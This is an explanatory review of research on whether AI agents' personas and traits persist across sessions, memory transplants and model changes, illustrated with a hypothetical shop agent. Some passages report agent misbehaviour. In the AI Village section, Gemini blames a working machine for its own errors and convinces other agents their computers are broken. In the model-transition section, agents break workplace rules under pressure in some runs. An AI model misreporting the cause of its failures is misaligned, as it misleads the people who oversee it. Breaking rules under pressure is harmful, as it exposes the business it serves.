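The experiments cover one model and one kind of harness, and they compressed the time between heartbeats. However, someone else reported the same fault in OpenClaw three months later, and its developers made sending the persona on every turn the default. Wren's harness also wakes it on a schedule, so the bicycle shop could log a resumed request and check whether it contains the text of SOUL.md. If the text is missing, rewriting Wren's character description won't help.

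### Notes that change an agent's outlook

An agent's own notes can alter its character even when the harness works properly. In the AI Village project, models from several companies work together on shared goals. The agents write their own memory files, summarise them when they get too long, and read them at every step along with the organisers' system prompt.

*The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, written by the project's organisers about five months after it began in April 2025, describes how an agent's notes can create a self-reinforcing outlook. For example, an agent that has noted 37 faults in a computer's interface is likely to mistake its next misplaced click for another fault and note a 38th. If a person explains that the interface works and the agent missed the button, the correction adds only one line to the notes. A summary of them will probably keep the complaint and may drop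 the correction.

Google's Gemini blamed a failing machine for its problems and sent out a plea for help, although the cause was mostly that it was clicking in the wrong places. After the organisers encouraged it, it became more persistent but kept blaming the machine, and it persuaded other agents that their computers were broken too. The organisers say that Gemini would give up on reading its email when discouraged but might eventually answer it when determined.

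These are informal observations without a comparison group. The underlying model probably mattered too, since Claude models in the same project mostly kept working steadily. The effect of an agent's notes is also hard to separate from that of its companions, which wrote most of the messages it received.

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, studied how agents change their own profiles under more controlled conditions. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world with scarce water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a copy it could revise when its new memories reached a set level of importance. At the lowest level tested, 5 of the 25 agents revised their profiles within 40 time steps, compared with one at the highest level.

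In a longer pilot, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompt asked agents to compare their old and new profiles and decide whether they had changed, which may have encouraged such statements. Agents didn't always behave differently after revising their profiles. An agent called Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade.

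### From identity and style to Big Five traits

Only *Persistent Personas?* and *Do AI Personas Grow?* measured Big Five traits, and both relied on answers to an inventory. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured ADHD symptoms, Ding and colleagues measured style, Fraile Navarro measured which identity an agent claimed, and Ng and colleagues measured stated moral boundaries. The AI Village account has no formal measure.

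An unchanged identity doesn't show that an agent's style or traits are unchanged. In six models that drifted in *ContextEcho*, the average gap was 0.09 points for questions such as "What is your name?" and 0.61 for questions about coding tastes. The style scores also can't substitute for Big Five scores. An agent that names a favourite programming language might seem more open or extraverted, but might just be less inclined to say that an AI has no preferences.

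An agent that loses its assigned identity may still show the assigned traits. One that calls itself Claude instead of Paul could be just as careful as before, because the default assistant tends to be careful or because the agent's notes still contain useful rules. Fraile Navarro did not test this.

Records of decisions provide more direct evidence, but stable behaviour can be misleading too. For *THEATRON* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues gave four models fixed investor personas, such as "loss aversion", and had them buy, hold or sell a share on each of 102 trading days. The personas changed the models' decisions, but some of the apparent stability came from repeating one action. The researchers detected this with entropy,

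*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of days on which the model chose each action. A model that holds every day has an entropy of 0. It is perfectly consistent, but it isn't showing loss aversion, which should make it respond differently to losses and gains. In the same way, an agent that refuses every booking would be consistently cautious and of no use to the shop.

If characters tend to fade towards the default assistant, those that differ most from it should drift the most. The ADHD results fit this, since ratings of the weak-symptom persona, which resembled the models' default manner, hardly changed. But those ratings started close to zero, so they couldn't have fallen much.

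Wren's SOUL.md describes it as careful and reserved. Models tend to be careful by default, so Wren might keep checking the calendar even if its persona prompt no longer had any effect. Its reserve is further from the default, so emails that grow longer and chattier would be a better early sign of drift.

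## Copying memory from one agent to another on the same model

Suppose the bicycle shop opens a second branch and sets up an agent there called Finch, on the same model as Wren. Finch should know what Wren has learned, such as which suppliers deliver late, but the shop wants Finch to be chatty where Wren is reserved. The shop could copy Wren's memory store and write a new SOUL.md, but this will work only if Wren's notes contain its knowledge but not its personality.

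### Separate files for persona and memory

Copying memory from one agent to another looks safe because of how developers organise an agent's files. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework, inspired by OpenClaw, that divides an agent's standing text into three parts. SOUL.md contains the agent's role, manner and lasting constraints. MEMORY.md contains knowledge from earlier sessions that a person or the agent chose to keep, and the agent can also search daily logs that go back 50 days. The third part contains instructions for the current project. The harness puts each part under its own heading so that the model can distinguish a description of itself from a memory or a task.

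Zhu and colleagues store an agent's identity separately from its accumulated knowledge because they expect an agent that mixes the two to become less predictable as its memory grows. The identity file, SOUL.md, stays fixed for the life of the agent, while notes accumulate in MEMORY.md. After the harness summarises a long conversation, it adds SOUL.md and the memory index again so that neither is lost.

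Keeping an agent's memory and personality profile in separate files makes it easy to copy one without the other, but the memory may still influence behavior that the profile is meant to control. The heading "Memory" may lead the model to treat the text below it as information, but the tone and attitude of that text can still affect what the model writes and does.

### How character gets into an agent's notes

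An agent's persona can affect both what it records and how it words it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent with an anxious persona would be more likely than a task-focused one to note that others had ignored it. When Wren double-booked a Tuesday, it wrote that it should read the calendar twice from now on. A more relaxed agent might have written that the customer was happy to come on Wednesday, or written nothing. If Finch reads Wren's note, it learns about the mistake and picks up a careful habit.

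In *Personalities at Play*, Samadi and Nixon (2026) measured how strongly traits appear in stored memories. They added an agent running on GPT-4o-mini to transcripts of 20 student discussions about personality disorders. The agent read each discussion in order and decided when to speak, but its remarks didn't change what the students said next. After every 20 messages, it wrote a memory with a summary, key points and a personal reflection. There were five personas, each with one Big Five trait set high and the other four set to medium.

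The researchers used LIWC word counts to compare each persona's language with that of the other four. The table gives the statistically significant differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Trait set high | In conversation | In stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | More positive emotion (0.14); small increases on four other measures (0.09 to 0.12) | More positive emotion (0.69) |
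| Agreeableness | None | More words about helping others (0.87) |
| Conscientiousness | Fewer words of certainty (−0.08) and negations (−0.07); more analytic style (0.06) | More words about achievement (0.96); more analytic style (0.51); fewer words about causes (−0.49) |
| Neuroticism | None | More anxiety (1.87), negative emotion (1.72) and use of "I" (0.57) |
| Openness | Slightly more words about insight (0.06) and thinking (0.07) | None |

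The contrast between conversation and memories was clearest for neuroticism. In conversation, anxiety words made up 0.18 percent of the neurotic agent's words and 0.16 percent of the other agents'. In the memories, the figures were 1.95 and 0.19 percent. A shop that read only the agent's messages would have seen little sign of the trait.

The result for openness is less informative, because openness may have affected the memories too weakly for the study to detect. With only 30 memories per trait, an effect had to reach about 0.4 to be significant, whereas the study could detect effects of 0.06 in the 8,109 conversational replies. Extraversion is a partial exception to the overall pattern, because four of its five measures differed significantly only in conversation.

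A more serious problem is that Samadi and Nixon instructed the agents to express their personality in the memories, which had to include a summary "from the personality's perspective" and a subjective interpretation of the discussion. One neurotic agent wrote that "the uncertainty can be overwhelming", and an extraverted agent wrote that it "felt energized". An agent that keeps plain notes on bookings would probably reveal less. The study therefore shows that memories can carry strong signs of a trait, but not how strong these signs are in ordinary notes. Samadi and Nixon also didn't give the memories to an agent with a different persona, so they couldn't see whether the trait would carry over.

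### The transplant experiment

Alisch and colleagues carried out such transplants. They built a closed world in which 50 agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats. The agents had no assigned task and decided for themselves whom to contact and what to write in their memories. All ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with fixed personas from a public collection. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total, which showed how much ordinary agents vary.

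At scheduled checkpoints, the software saved each agent's persona prompt, memory store and conversation history. The researchers then tested copies of the saved agents outside the world, so that the tests couldn't influence later events. They calculated 105 metrics from the 40 tasks in the test battery.

For the transplants, the researchers used a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. It scored about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary agents on the battery. The researchers paired it with 20 of them and created two hybrids for each pair, one with the ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memory, and the other with the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agent's memory. They averaged the results over ten checkpoints, leaving out the starting point, when the memories were still empty.

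The table shows how far each kind of agent was from the average ordinary agent across all 105 metrics. A distance of 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent got at any checkpoint. Ordinary agents have a distance above 0 because each differs a little from the average.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

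The ordinary agents and the authoritarian one differ by 0.711 (0.898 − 0.187). Replacing only an ordinary agent's memory moved its score by 0.417, or 59 percent of that gap, and replacing only its persona prompt moved it by 0.380, or 53 percent. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60 percent.

Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average advantage was 0.037 (90 percent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.063), which is too small to matter much in practice, and the first pair studied showed no detectable difference. More importantly, the memory store, which developers tend to think of as a place for facts, affected the agents about as much as the text written to define their character.

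The content of the copied memory seems to matter. In the opposite transplant, the authoritarian agent received an ordinary agent's memory and moved closer to the ordinary agents, from 0.898 to 0.567. Any unfamiliar memory might confuse an agent and make its answers unusual, but confusion doesn't easily explain a shift toward the ordinary agents.

Results varied more among the hybrids that combined the authoritarian persona with 20 different ordinary memories (a standard deviation of 0.075) than among those that combined the authoritarian memory with 20 different ordinary personas (0.043). Alisch and colleagues take this as a further sign that an agent's behaviour depends more on its memory than on its persona.

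### Why the two shifts add up to more than the whole

The two shifts add up to 112 percent of the gap, so they can't be the shares of the agent's character that come from memory and persona. If the effects simply added, an agent with both the authoritarian persona and the authoritarian memory would be at

0.187 + 0.417 + 0.380 = 0.984.

The authoritarian agent, which had both the authoritarian persona and the memory, averaged 0.898. Its memory added 0.417 to the average of an ordinary persona but only 0.331 to that of the authoritarian one.

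One explanation is that the persona prompt and the memory overlap. The authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, so its notes probably repeat some attitudes from its prompt. If the prompt tells an agent to give orders and the notes are full of orders, either could make another agent bossier, but using both needn't double the effect.

Another explanation is geometric. The scale measures how far an agent is from the average but not in which direction, and distances in different directions don't add up. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start, not 7. If persona and memory moved an agent at right angles to each other, their combined distance would be roughly

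√(0.604² + 0.567²) ≈ 0.83,

which isn't far from the observed 0.898. This calculation ignores the ordinary variation between agents, but it shows that the figures could fit two largely separate effects as well as two overlapping ones. On a plot of the two main dimensions of the battery, the hybrids lie between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, so at least part of each shift was towards the donor. The distances alone don't show how much of its character is in each text.

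The results also don't show which Big Five traits moved, because the paper doesn't list the 105 metrics or give separate transplant results for each trait. It includes Big Five ratings by a judge model, but the researchers used them to study which agents became close contacts. The results have some connection with extraversion, because an agent's position on the personality battery's main dimension predicted how extraverted its messages were. A shop still can't tell from these results whether Finch would pick up Wren's conscientiousness, its reserve, both or neither.

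### Transplants in a running world

The battery shows only how the hybrids respond to test tasks, so Alisch and colleagues also put transplanted agents back into the world. They restarted the world from its final state three times and ran each version for 24 hours. The first version was unchanged. In the second, an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory store and conversation history. In the third, the authoritarian agent kept its persona but received the ordinary agent's memory store and history.

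Before acting or ending its turn, an agent writes a short narration of its reasoning. The researchers compared the words in each transplanted agent's narrations with those of two unchanged agents, one that had supplied its memory and history and one that had supplied its persona, using a measure that gives more weight to distinctive words. In all 88 narration turns (45 for one transplanted agent and 43 for the other), the wording was closer to that of the agent that had supplied the memory and history.

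That result is less decisive than it sounds because the authoritarian agent had stopped acting before the original world ended, so its memory and history were those of an inactive agent. The ordinary agent that received them took no actions on the platforms in 24 hours, compared with 49 in the unchanged version. The authoritarian agent that received the ordinary agent's memory and history became slightly active, taking 4 actions. Both results fit the idea that behaviour follows memory and history, but an agent's inactivity is little evidence about its personality.

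The conversation history also makes the result hard to interpret. An agent that continues a transcript may keep behaving the same way, as the agent Paul sometimes did without its persona prompt. The 88 turns could therefore be due more to the transcript than to the memory store, and anyone who copied only MEMORY.md might see a much weaker effect.

Another test used two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who had different regular contacts. After they swapped memories and histories, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's past sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in the unchanged version. It sent 37 percent of them to Leonard's former contacts and 10 percent to Jacquelynn's. Mary, a regular contact of Leonard's before the swap, stopped writing to the agent with his persona and began writing to the one with his memories.

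To combine the live tests, the researchers calculated an index for each measure:

(transplanted agent − same agent unchanged) / (donor − same agent unchanged).

A value of 0 means the agent behaved as it would have without the transplant, and 1 means it behaved like the donor. Suppose Finch's emails averaged 100 words before it received Wren's notes and 70 afterwards, and Wren's averaged 40. The index would be (70 − 100)/(40 − 100) = 0.5. The table gives the averages for four agents that received another agent's memory and history and two that received another agent's persona prompt.

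| Measure | Memory and history | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages as a share of all messages | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Trait profile | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of items read | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The trait profile comes closest to measuring whether personality carries over. The researchers calculated it by running the agents' text through another model and measuring that model's activations along 240 trait directions and the assistant axis. Copying the donor's memory and history moved the recipient's profile about halfway to the donor's, while copying the persona prompt barely changed it. Both kinds of transplant changed how active the agents were.

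These averages come from only six transplanted agents and two pairs, and some are erratic. In number of messages sent, one agent overshot its donor by a factor of more than four. The persona prompt also had some effect. When an agent was given Leonard's past, the wording of its messages moved towards his but stayed closer to that of its own earlier ones. Alisch and colleagues infer that the persona shaped the wording, while memory and history determined what the agent said and to whom.

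On Moltbook, by contrast, the persona file had the strongest effect on behaviour. But some of those files contained detailed style instructions, and each session began with a reminder to follow them. A persona prompt that describes a person's background may have less influence on an agent that already has a long history.

### How far the result extends

All 20 pairs in the main experiment had the same extreme donor, an authoritarian agent. Its notes probably differ sharply from other agents' notes, which makes any effect easy to detect. Wren and Finch are much more alike, so Wren's notes might move Finch halfway toward Wren's personality, but the difference between the two is too small for customers to notice. A different donor might also have a persona that overrides its recipient's memory, or a memory that reflects little of its personality.

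The agents' situation may have made memory more influential too. They had no assigned work, so their notes were largely about themselves and each other, and they used these notes to help decide what to do next. An agent that handles bookings gets its tasks from customers and spends much of its time following a procedure. Its notes could still affect how carefully it follows the procedure, but they have less influence on which tasks it does. The transplants also used only one underlying model, and another might respond differently to the same notes.

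### Rewriting the memory as neutral facts

The main experiment shows that memory can change an agent, but it does not identify which part of the memory causes the change. The cause could be the facts, the selection of facts, the tone, or rules that the donor wrote for itself. Alisch and colleagues did not include a version of the authoritarian memory rewritten as neutral facts, which would help separate these explanations.

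In such a test, someone other than the donor would rewrite its notes to keep the events, names and dates but remove opinions, feelings and resolutions. The researchers would then give the recipient the original notes in one run and the neutral version in another. If *d*₀ is the recipient's distance with its own memory, *d*₁ its distance with the original donor memory, and *d*₂ its distance with the neutral version, the share of the shift that disappears is

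(*d*₁ − *d*₂) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀).

If the three distances were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the share would be 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, so most of the effect would have come from what the rewriting removed. If the neutral version also produced a distance of 0.6, the share would be 0, and removing opinions and tone from an agent's notes would not reduce the spread of its character.

The rewriting would be harder than it sounds. Wren's note about the double-booked Tuesday contains a fact and a rule, which is to read the calendar twice. A neutral version might keep only the fact: "Two customers had the same appointment on a Tuesday." But the rule may be the most useful thing Wren learned, and it is also what would make Finch careful. For some traits, especially conscientiousness, it may not be possible to cleanly separate a good working habit from the knowledge behind it.

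A neutral version would also keep the donor's choice of facts. If an anxious agent recorded ten complaints and no compliments, ten neutrally worded complaints could still make the recipient wary. To test for this, the researchers could have a second agent with a different persona take notes on the same events, then rewrite both sets of notes in the same style. Any remaining difference in the recipients' behaviour would come from which facts each agent recorded.

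Yoshizawa and Kanai propose a similar experiment. They would compare an agent that has its own memories with one that never had the experiences but has the same contents written into its memory by a third party in different words. They predict that both agents will behave alike in matters that concern the self, as long as the contents are equivalent. The experiment would change only the wording and origin of the memories and keep the agent's beliefs and commitments, so it would complement the other experiment but not show what happens when the commitments are gone.

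Another of their proposed tests would change only whose memory it is. One agent would read that it had made a commitment, and another would read that a different agent had made the same commitment. The shop could try this with Finch by copying Wren's notes word for word but labeling them "Notes from Wren, the agent at the other branch". If the label made Finch treat the notes as information about a colleague, Finch might learn about the late suppliers without adopting Wren's manner. Adding a label would be much easier than rewriting every note, although the model might still imitate the notes' style.

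### Having a history and imitating a profile

A neutral memory is useful only if the recipient can still use what the donor knew, so the shop needs to test the recipient's knowledge as well as its traits. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a way to check whether an agent is drawing on a particular history or just playing a character that fits its profile.

Their example is two agents named Mara, both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If someone asks where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto, a model that has only the shared profile can invent a tea shop. That answer would be in character for both, but it would be a false memory for the Mara who worked in Seattle.

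He and Yu distinguish three easily confused abilities. Persona consistency means fitting a description, and memory competence means finding and using recorded facts. Situated identity also requires the agent to know what its record contains and not to claim experiences that belong to someone else or that come only from the underlying model's general knowledge.

They also prove a limit on what a profile can do. Suppose *m* histories share one profile, and no answer to a question is correct for more than one of them. A model that sees only the profile has the same probability of giving each answer, whichever history it is supposed to have. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of a correct answer for each history, they can't add up to more than 1, so

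(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *m* ≤ 1/*m*.

A model's average accuracy across the two Maras can't exceed 50 percent. For example, a model that describes a Kyoto tea shop 70 percent of the time and denies having lived in Japan 30 percent of the time is right 70 percent of the time for one Mara and 30 percent for the other. Playing the role better can't raise the average, because the profile doesn't show which Mara the model is playing.

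A pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the expected result. With only the profile, both models scored 0 percent on questions that could tell the histories apart. They scored below the 50 percent limit because their answers almost always fitted neither history, as an answer of "I don't know" would. With access to the history in some form, they scored 87.5 to 100 percent. The pilot had only two pairs of invented histories and 22 questions, ten of which met the conditions of the proof. The full benchmark, with 50 histories and about 10,000 questions, was still only a plan.

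In the pilot, both models scored 100 percent when given the history as structured records of memories, beliefs and relationships, and 91.7 percent when given the full chronicle of events. The difference is too small to show that structured records are better, but reorganising a history evidently doesn't have to make it less usable, which is encouraging for the idea of neutral notes.

The test can't show whether personality carries over, because both Maras have the same personality by design. An agent could answer every question about Wren's past correctly and still be as chatty as the shop wants, and an agent that knows nothing about the double-booked Tuesday could be just as careful and reserved as Wren.

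The shop could therefore test three copies of Finch: one with an empty memory, one with Wren's original notes and one with a neutral version of those notes. It would first ask each copy which suppliers deliver late, then give all three the same simulated bookings and compare how long their emails are and how often they check the calendar. If the copy with the neutral notes knows the suppliers but writes emails as long as the empty-memory copy's, Wren's knowledge has carried over without its reserve. The calendar checks would show whether Wren's carefulness was lost as well.

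## Loading the same persona and memory into a different model

Replacing Wren's model leaves SOUL.md and the memory store unchanged, but a network with different weights now reads them. Copying Wren's notes to Finch, by contrast, changes the text and keeps the model the same. Developers routinely replace models because providers retire old ones and newer ones may be cheaper or more capable. They usually expect the agent to stay the same.

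### Drift beyond the variation between reruns

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They write an agent as

*A* = (*M*, Σ, *P*),

where *M* is the model, Σ is the external state (the persona, memories and standing rules that the developer controls), and *P* is the protocol, which covers the task and the format of the prompts. A model transition replaces *M* and keeps Σ and *P* the same.

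An agent's results vary somewhat from run to run, so a difference after the switch doesn't prove that the agent has changed. The researchers therefore ran each agent twice on the same model. They counted drift only if the difference between models was larger than the difference between reruns and its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

The agents had to follow workplace rules under pressure. The researchers took one scenario from each of the 12 regulated fields in the PACT benchmark, then varied the type of pressure and the wording of the instructions to produce 96 items. The persona was a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" that treats rules as non-negotiable. Its memory described three occasions when it had resisted pressure, such as a manager's request to skip a verification step.

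Each run began with a question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose from a list of options in the scenario, and chose again after someone challenged its decision. A separate model scored the answers. Each of the three models ran under four conditions: with the persona and memory, with them a second time, without them, and with an extra note about the change of model. With five repetitions per item, that made 5,760 runs.

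The table shows the percentage of final decisions that followed the rules. The DeepSeek and GLM figures without persona and memory are derived from the published effects.

| Model | With persona and memory | Without them | Effect in points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1 | 91.2 | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8 | 94.0 | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

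Switching models changed rule-following by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek, which was not significant. Reruns on the same model differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The result for Gemma and DeepSeek is weak because its interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The difference between GLM and Gemma could matter in practice. Gemma broke the rules in 2.9 percent of runs and GLM in 6.2 percent, so a company that moved this agent from Gemma to GLM might see about twice as many violations.

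Kang and colleagues also tested whether the state (the persona and memory) or the new model had more influence on behavior after a switch. They compared the new agent with the old agent and with the new model without the persona and memory files. When the agent moved from Gemma to GLM, it ended up 3.3 points from the old agent and 0.2 from GLM without the files, so the model dominated. When it moved from GLM to Gemma, it was 3.3 points from the old agent and 5.8 from Gemma without the files, which counts as state dominance.

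That label can mislead, because the files had a large effect on Gemma but didn't bring it closer to the agent it replaced. Gemma was 2.6 points below the GLM agent without the files and 3.3 points above it with them. The files also didn't make the three models more alike. The highest and lowest rates were 2.8 points apart without the files and 3.3 points apart with them.

GLM and DeepSeek, the stable pair, were also about 0.7 points apart without the persona and memory, so the simpler explanation for their stability is that they already behaved alike. Kang and colleagues instead suggest that some models are compatible enough for external state to carry an agent's identity between them.

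These differences did not appear in the agents' stated commitment to the rules, which the judge rated 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, even when the agent had no persona or memory. A harder question might have separated the models. The note about the change of model, which assured the agent that its identity and values were the same, had no significant effect. For the bicycle shop, a better check than asking Wren about its commitment would be to run the same simulated bookings twice on its old model and once on the new one, while the old one is still available.

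This study measures rule-following, not Big Five traits. The persona resembles a conscientious character, but the test didn't cover other parts of conscientiousness, such as orderliness, or any of the other four traits. The experimenters wrote the memory and gave every model the same three short entries, whereas an agent that has worked for months has a much longer memory in its own words. In transplants between agents on the same model, memory of that kind affected behaviour about as much as the persona did, so it might preserve more of an agent's behaviour across a change of model than three short entries can.

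### Which kinds of memory stay useful

The new model must also be able to read the accumulated memory store. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They invented 48 histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

In one format, a model summarised the history in free-form notes. In another, it filled in fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other model's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

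| Memory format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2 | 33.9 |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8 | 98.8 |

With fixed fields, it made almost no difference which model had written the memory. With free-form notes, Llama scored 9.9 points higher using Qwen's notes than its own, and Qwen scored 13.3 points lower using Llama's, probably because Qwen took better notes. Both models scored about 47 percent with Qwen's notes. With Llama's notes, Llama scored 38 percent and Qwen 34 percent. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes contained 86 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's contained 65 percent.

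Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the accuracy lost with free-form notes to information lost or damaged when the notes were written. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help. If a shop upgrades Wren to a better model, the new model will therefore still lack whatever the old one left out of the notes.

The original records can sometimes restore the lost accuracy. The researchers tried to bring it back to 90 percent of what the new model achieved with its own notes. Rewriting the old notes never reached that level. Rebuilding them from the full history reached it for 34 of the 48 histories when Qwen rebuilt them, but for none when Llama did, because Llama ran out of room before finishing. The shop should probably keep Wren's original emails as well as the notes about them, if its privacy rules allow that.

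An intact memory doesn't help if the agent can't find the right part of it. Many agents search their memory by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from each piece of text. When Goyal and Ray upgraded that model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they recomputed every embedding but by only 5.0 if they recomputed half, and the system gave no error message in the second case. If an agent seems forgetful after an upgrade, the cause may be its embeddings rather than the new language model.

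The evidence for fixed fields is also limited. The researchers designed the fields to fit the invented histories, but a customer's long complaint about a squeaking brake might not fit any of them. They tested only two models, both small by current standards.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Rosetta Memory*. One model took notes on evidence for a factual question, and then either the same model or a different one answered from the notes. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct one. Scores were higher when the same model wrote and read the notes, by 13.7 points on one set of questions and 25.9 on another.

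The same advantage averages only 1.7 points in the free-form notes that Goyal and Ray studied. The difference may come from the task, since Yang and colleagues told the note-takers to leave out the final answer, so the second model had more to work out. Their figures are also rough because they used only 34 questions from each set.

They then trained two small models, one to rewrite notes before storage and one to adapt them for whichever model would read them. This almost eliminated the advantage of using the same model. It also raised average scores from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first set and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second.

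In one example, the question was which of two film directors is younger. GPT-5.4-mini's note included a reminder to look up a missing birth date. The rewritten note, which also drew on newly retrieved evidence, gave only the films, the directors and their birth years. The translator removed the first model's search plan and most of its uncertainty. A similar method might separate Wren's knowledge from its manner, but Yang and colleagues tested only whether the answers were correct.

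### Why knowledge can survive when character changes

Facts in an agent's memory are more likely than its personality traits to carry over to a new model. If the notes record that a supplier delivers on Thursdays, almost any competent model that reads them will give the right delivery day. The persona line "You are careful and reserved" leaves much more open. It fits a two-line email or a six-line one, and checking the calendar once or three times. The model's training largely determines which of these it does, so a new model may behave differently even though it interprets the line correctly.

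The evidence fits this explanation. The fixed fields that transferred well between models leave almost no room for tone or attitude, while the persona in the rule-following study clearly affected only one model in three. In records of working agents, models also differ in habits that a persona file may never mention, such as how often they state a plan or say "please".

Specific instructions already seem to work better than trait words. If the explanation is right, they should also carry over better to a different model, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of instruction.

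If the old and new models are both careful by default, Wren may seem unchanged even when a broken search index keeps it from finding half its notes.

### Defining the agent by its stored state

Some developers avoid the problem of changed behaviour by defining the agent as what they keep. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe a persistent agent as

𝒫 = (*I*, *M*, *B*).

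Here *I* is the stored identity, *M* is the memory, including unfinished work, and *B* is the "body", meaning the agent's own code, prompts, tools and policies. *M* stood for the model in the previous formula, but in this one the model isn't part of the agent. The model, the harness that runs it, the server and chat accounts are all replaceable.

On this view, an agent remains the same agent if its identity, memory and body have an unbroken, authorised history. Identical files aren't enough, because anyone can copy them. If the shop moved Wren to a new server and left the old one running, two agents could both answer email as Wren and book the same appointment. To prevent this, the migration procedure blocks the old copy, saves its state, checks that state on the new system, and only then lets the new copy act.

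Zhao and Zhao moved an agent with an existing history from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from the coding tool Codex to Claude Code, which changed both model and harness, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its stored identity, memory and records of 22 past tasks survived. In a later test, five newly created agents each started a simple calculation in Codex, finished it in another system, Muse, and returned to Codex. All five succeeded on the first attempt, although an operator supervised them.

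These tests show that an agent can keep its records and unfinished work when it moves to a different model. Zhao and Zhao state that they are not claiming models are interchangeable in quality or personality, and they treat faithful behaviour as a separate question. By their definition, Wren would still be Wren even if the move made it chatty and careless. That definition is a reasonable way to decide which copy may confirm bookings, but the shop can't use it to determine whether customers will notice a difference.

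### What people notice when they switch

Ordinary users can now move memories between products too, but the official tools mainly transfer information about the user. Google added an import feature to its Gemini app in March 2026. According to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), it transfers preferences, relationships and personal facts, and users can also upload their old chats.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests that people moving to Claude ask their old assistant to list everything it has stored, including instructions about tone. Those instructions could make Claude sound more like the old assistant. But Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

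People with AI companions try to carry over much more. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws partly on 13 interviews, and several interviewees described moving a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another system. They generally copied long memory logs and custom instructions. One said her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", but was "maybe a little less poetic". Participants also thought each system had its own personality. They found Claude kind but less spontaneous than GPT-4o, and compared Grok to a "frat-boy".

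Far more users moved their companions after China introduced new rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Several providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote and about 3,400 comments and replies for *When AI Companions Disappear*. Many users had moved persona descriptions, prompts and chat histories elsewhere. One felt that the companion had become someone else, while another found that conversation still came naturally and that details from earlier chats were still there.

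Some bad results had causes other than the model. Some services stored the imported history but failed to retrieve it when it was relevant, and one companion referred to shared events that had never happened. Other companions could no longer send messages first. A user might experience any of these problems as a change of personality. But Yuan and colleagues also describe cases where the same prompts led to unfamiliar behaviour on a new model.

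Users disagree about whether a companion can move to a different model. Some users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) treated the model as a place where the companion runs, as in "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." A user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) said of a companion on GPT-4o, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." One person in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, expected that they could recreate a character elsewhere but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

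These accounts can't show how often a personality carries over to a new model, because people who are upset or delighted are more likely to post. They also don't include a rerun on the old model for comparison. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that users reported shifts in personality even when the model version had not changed, so some of the differences people notice after a move may be ordinary variation.

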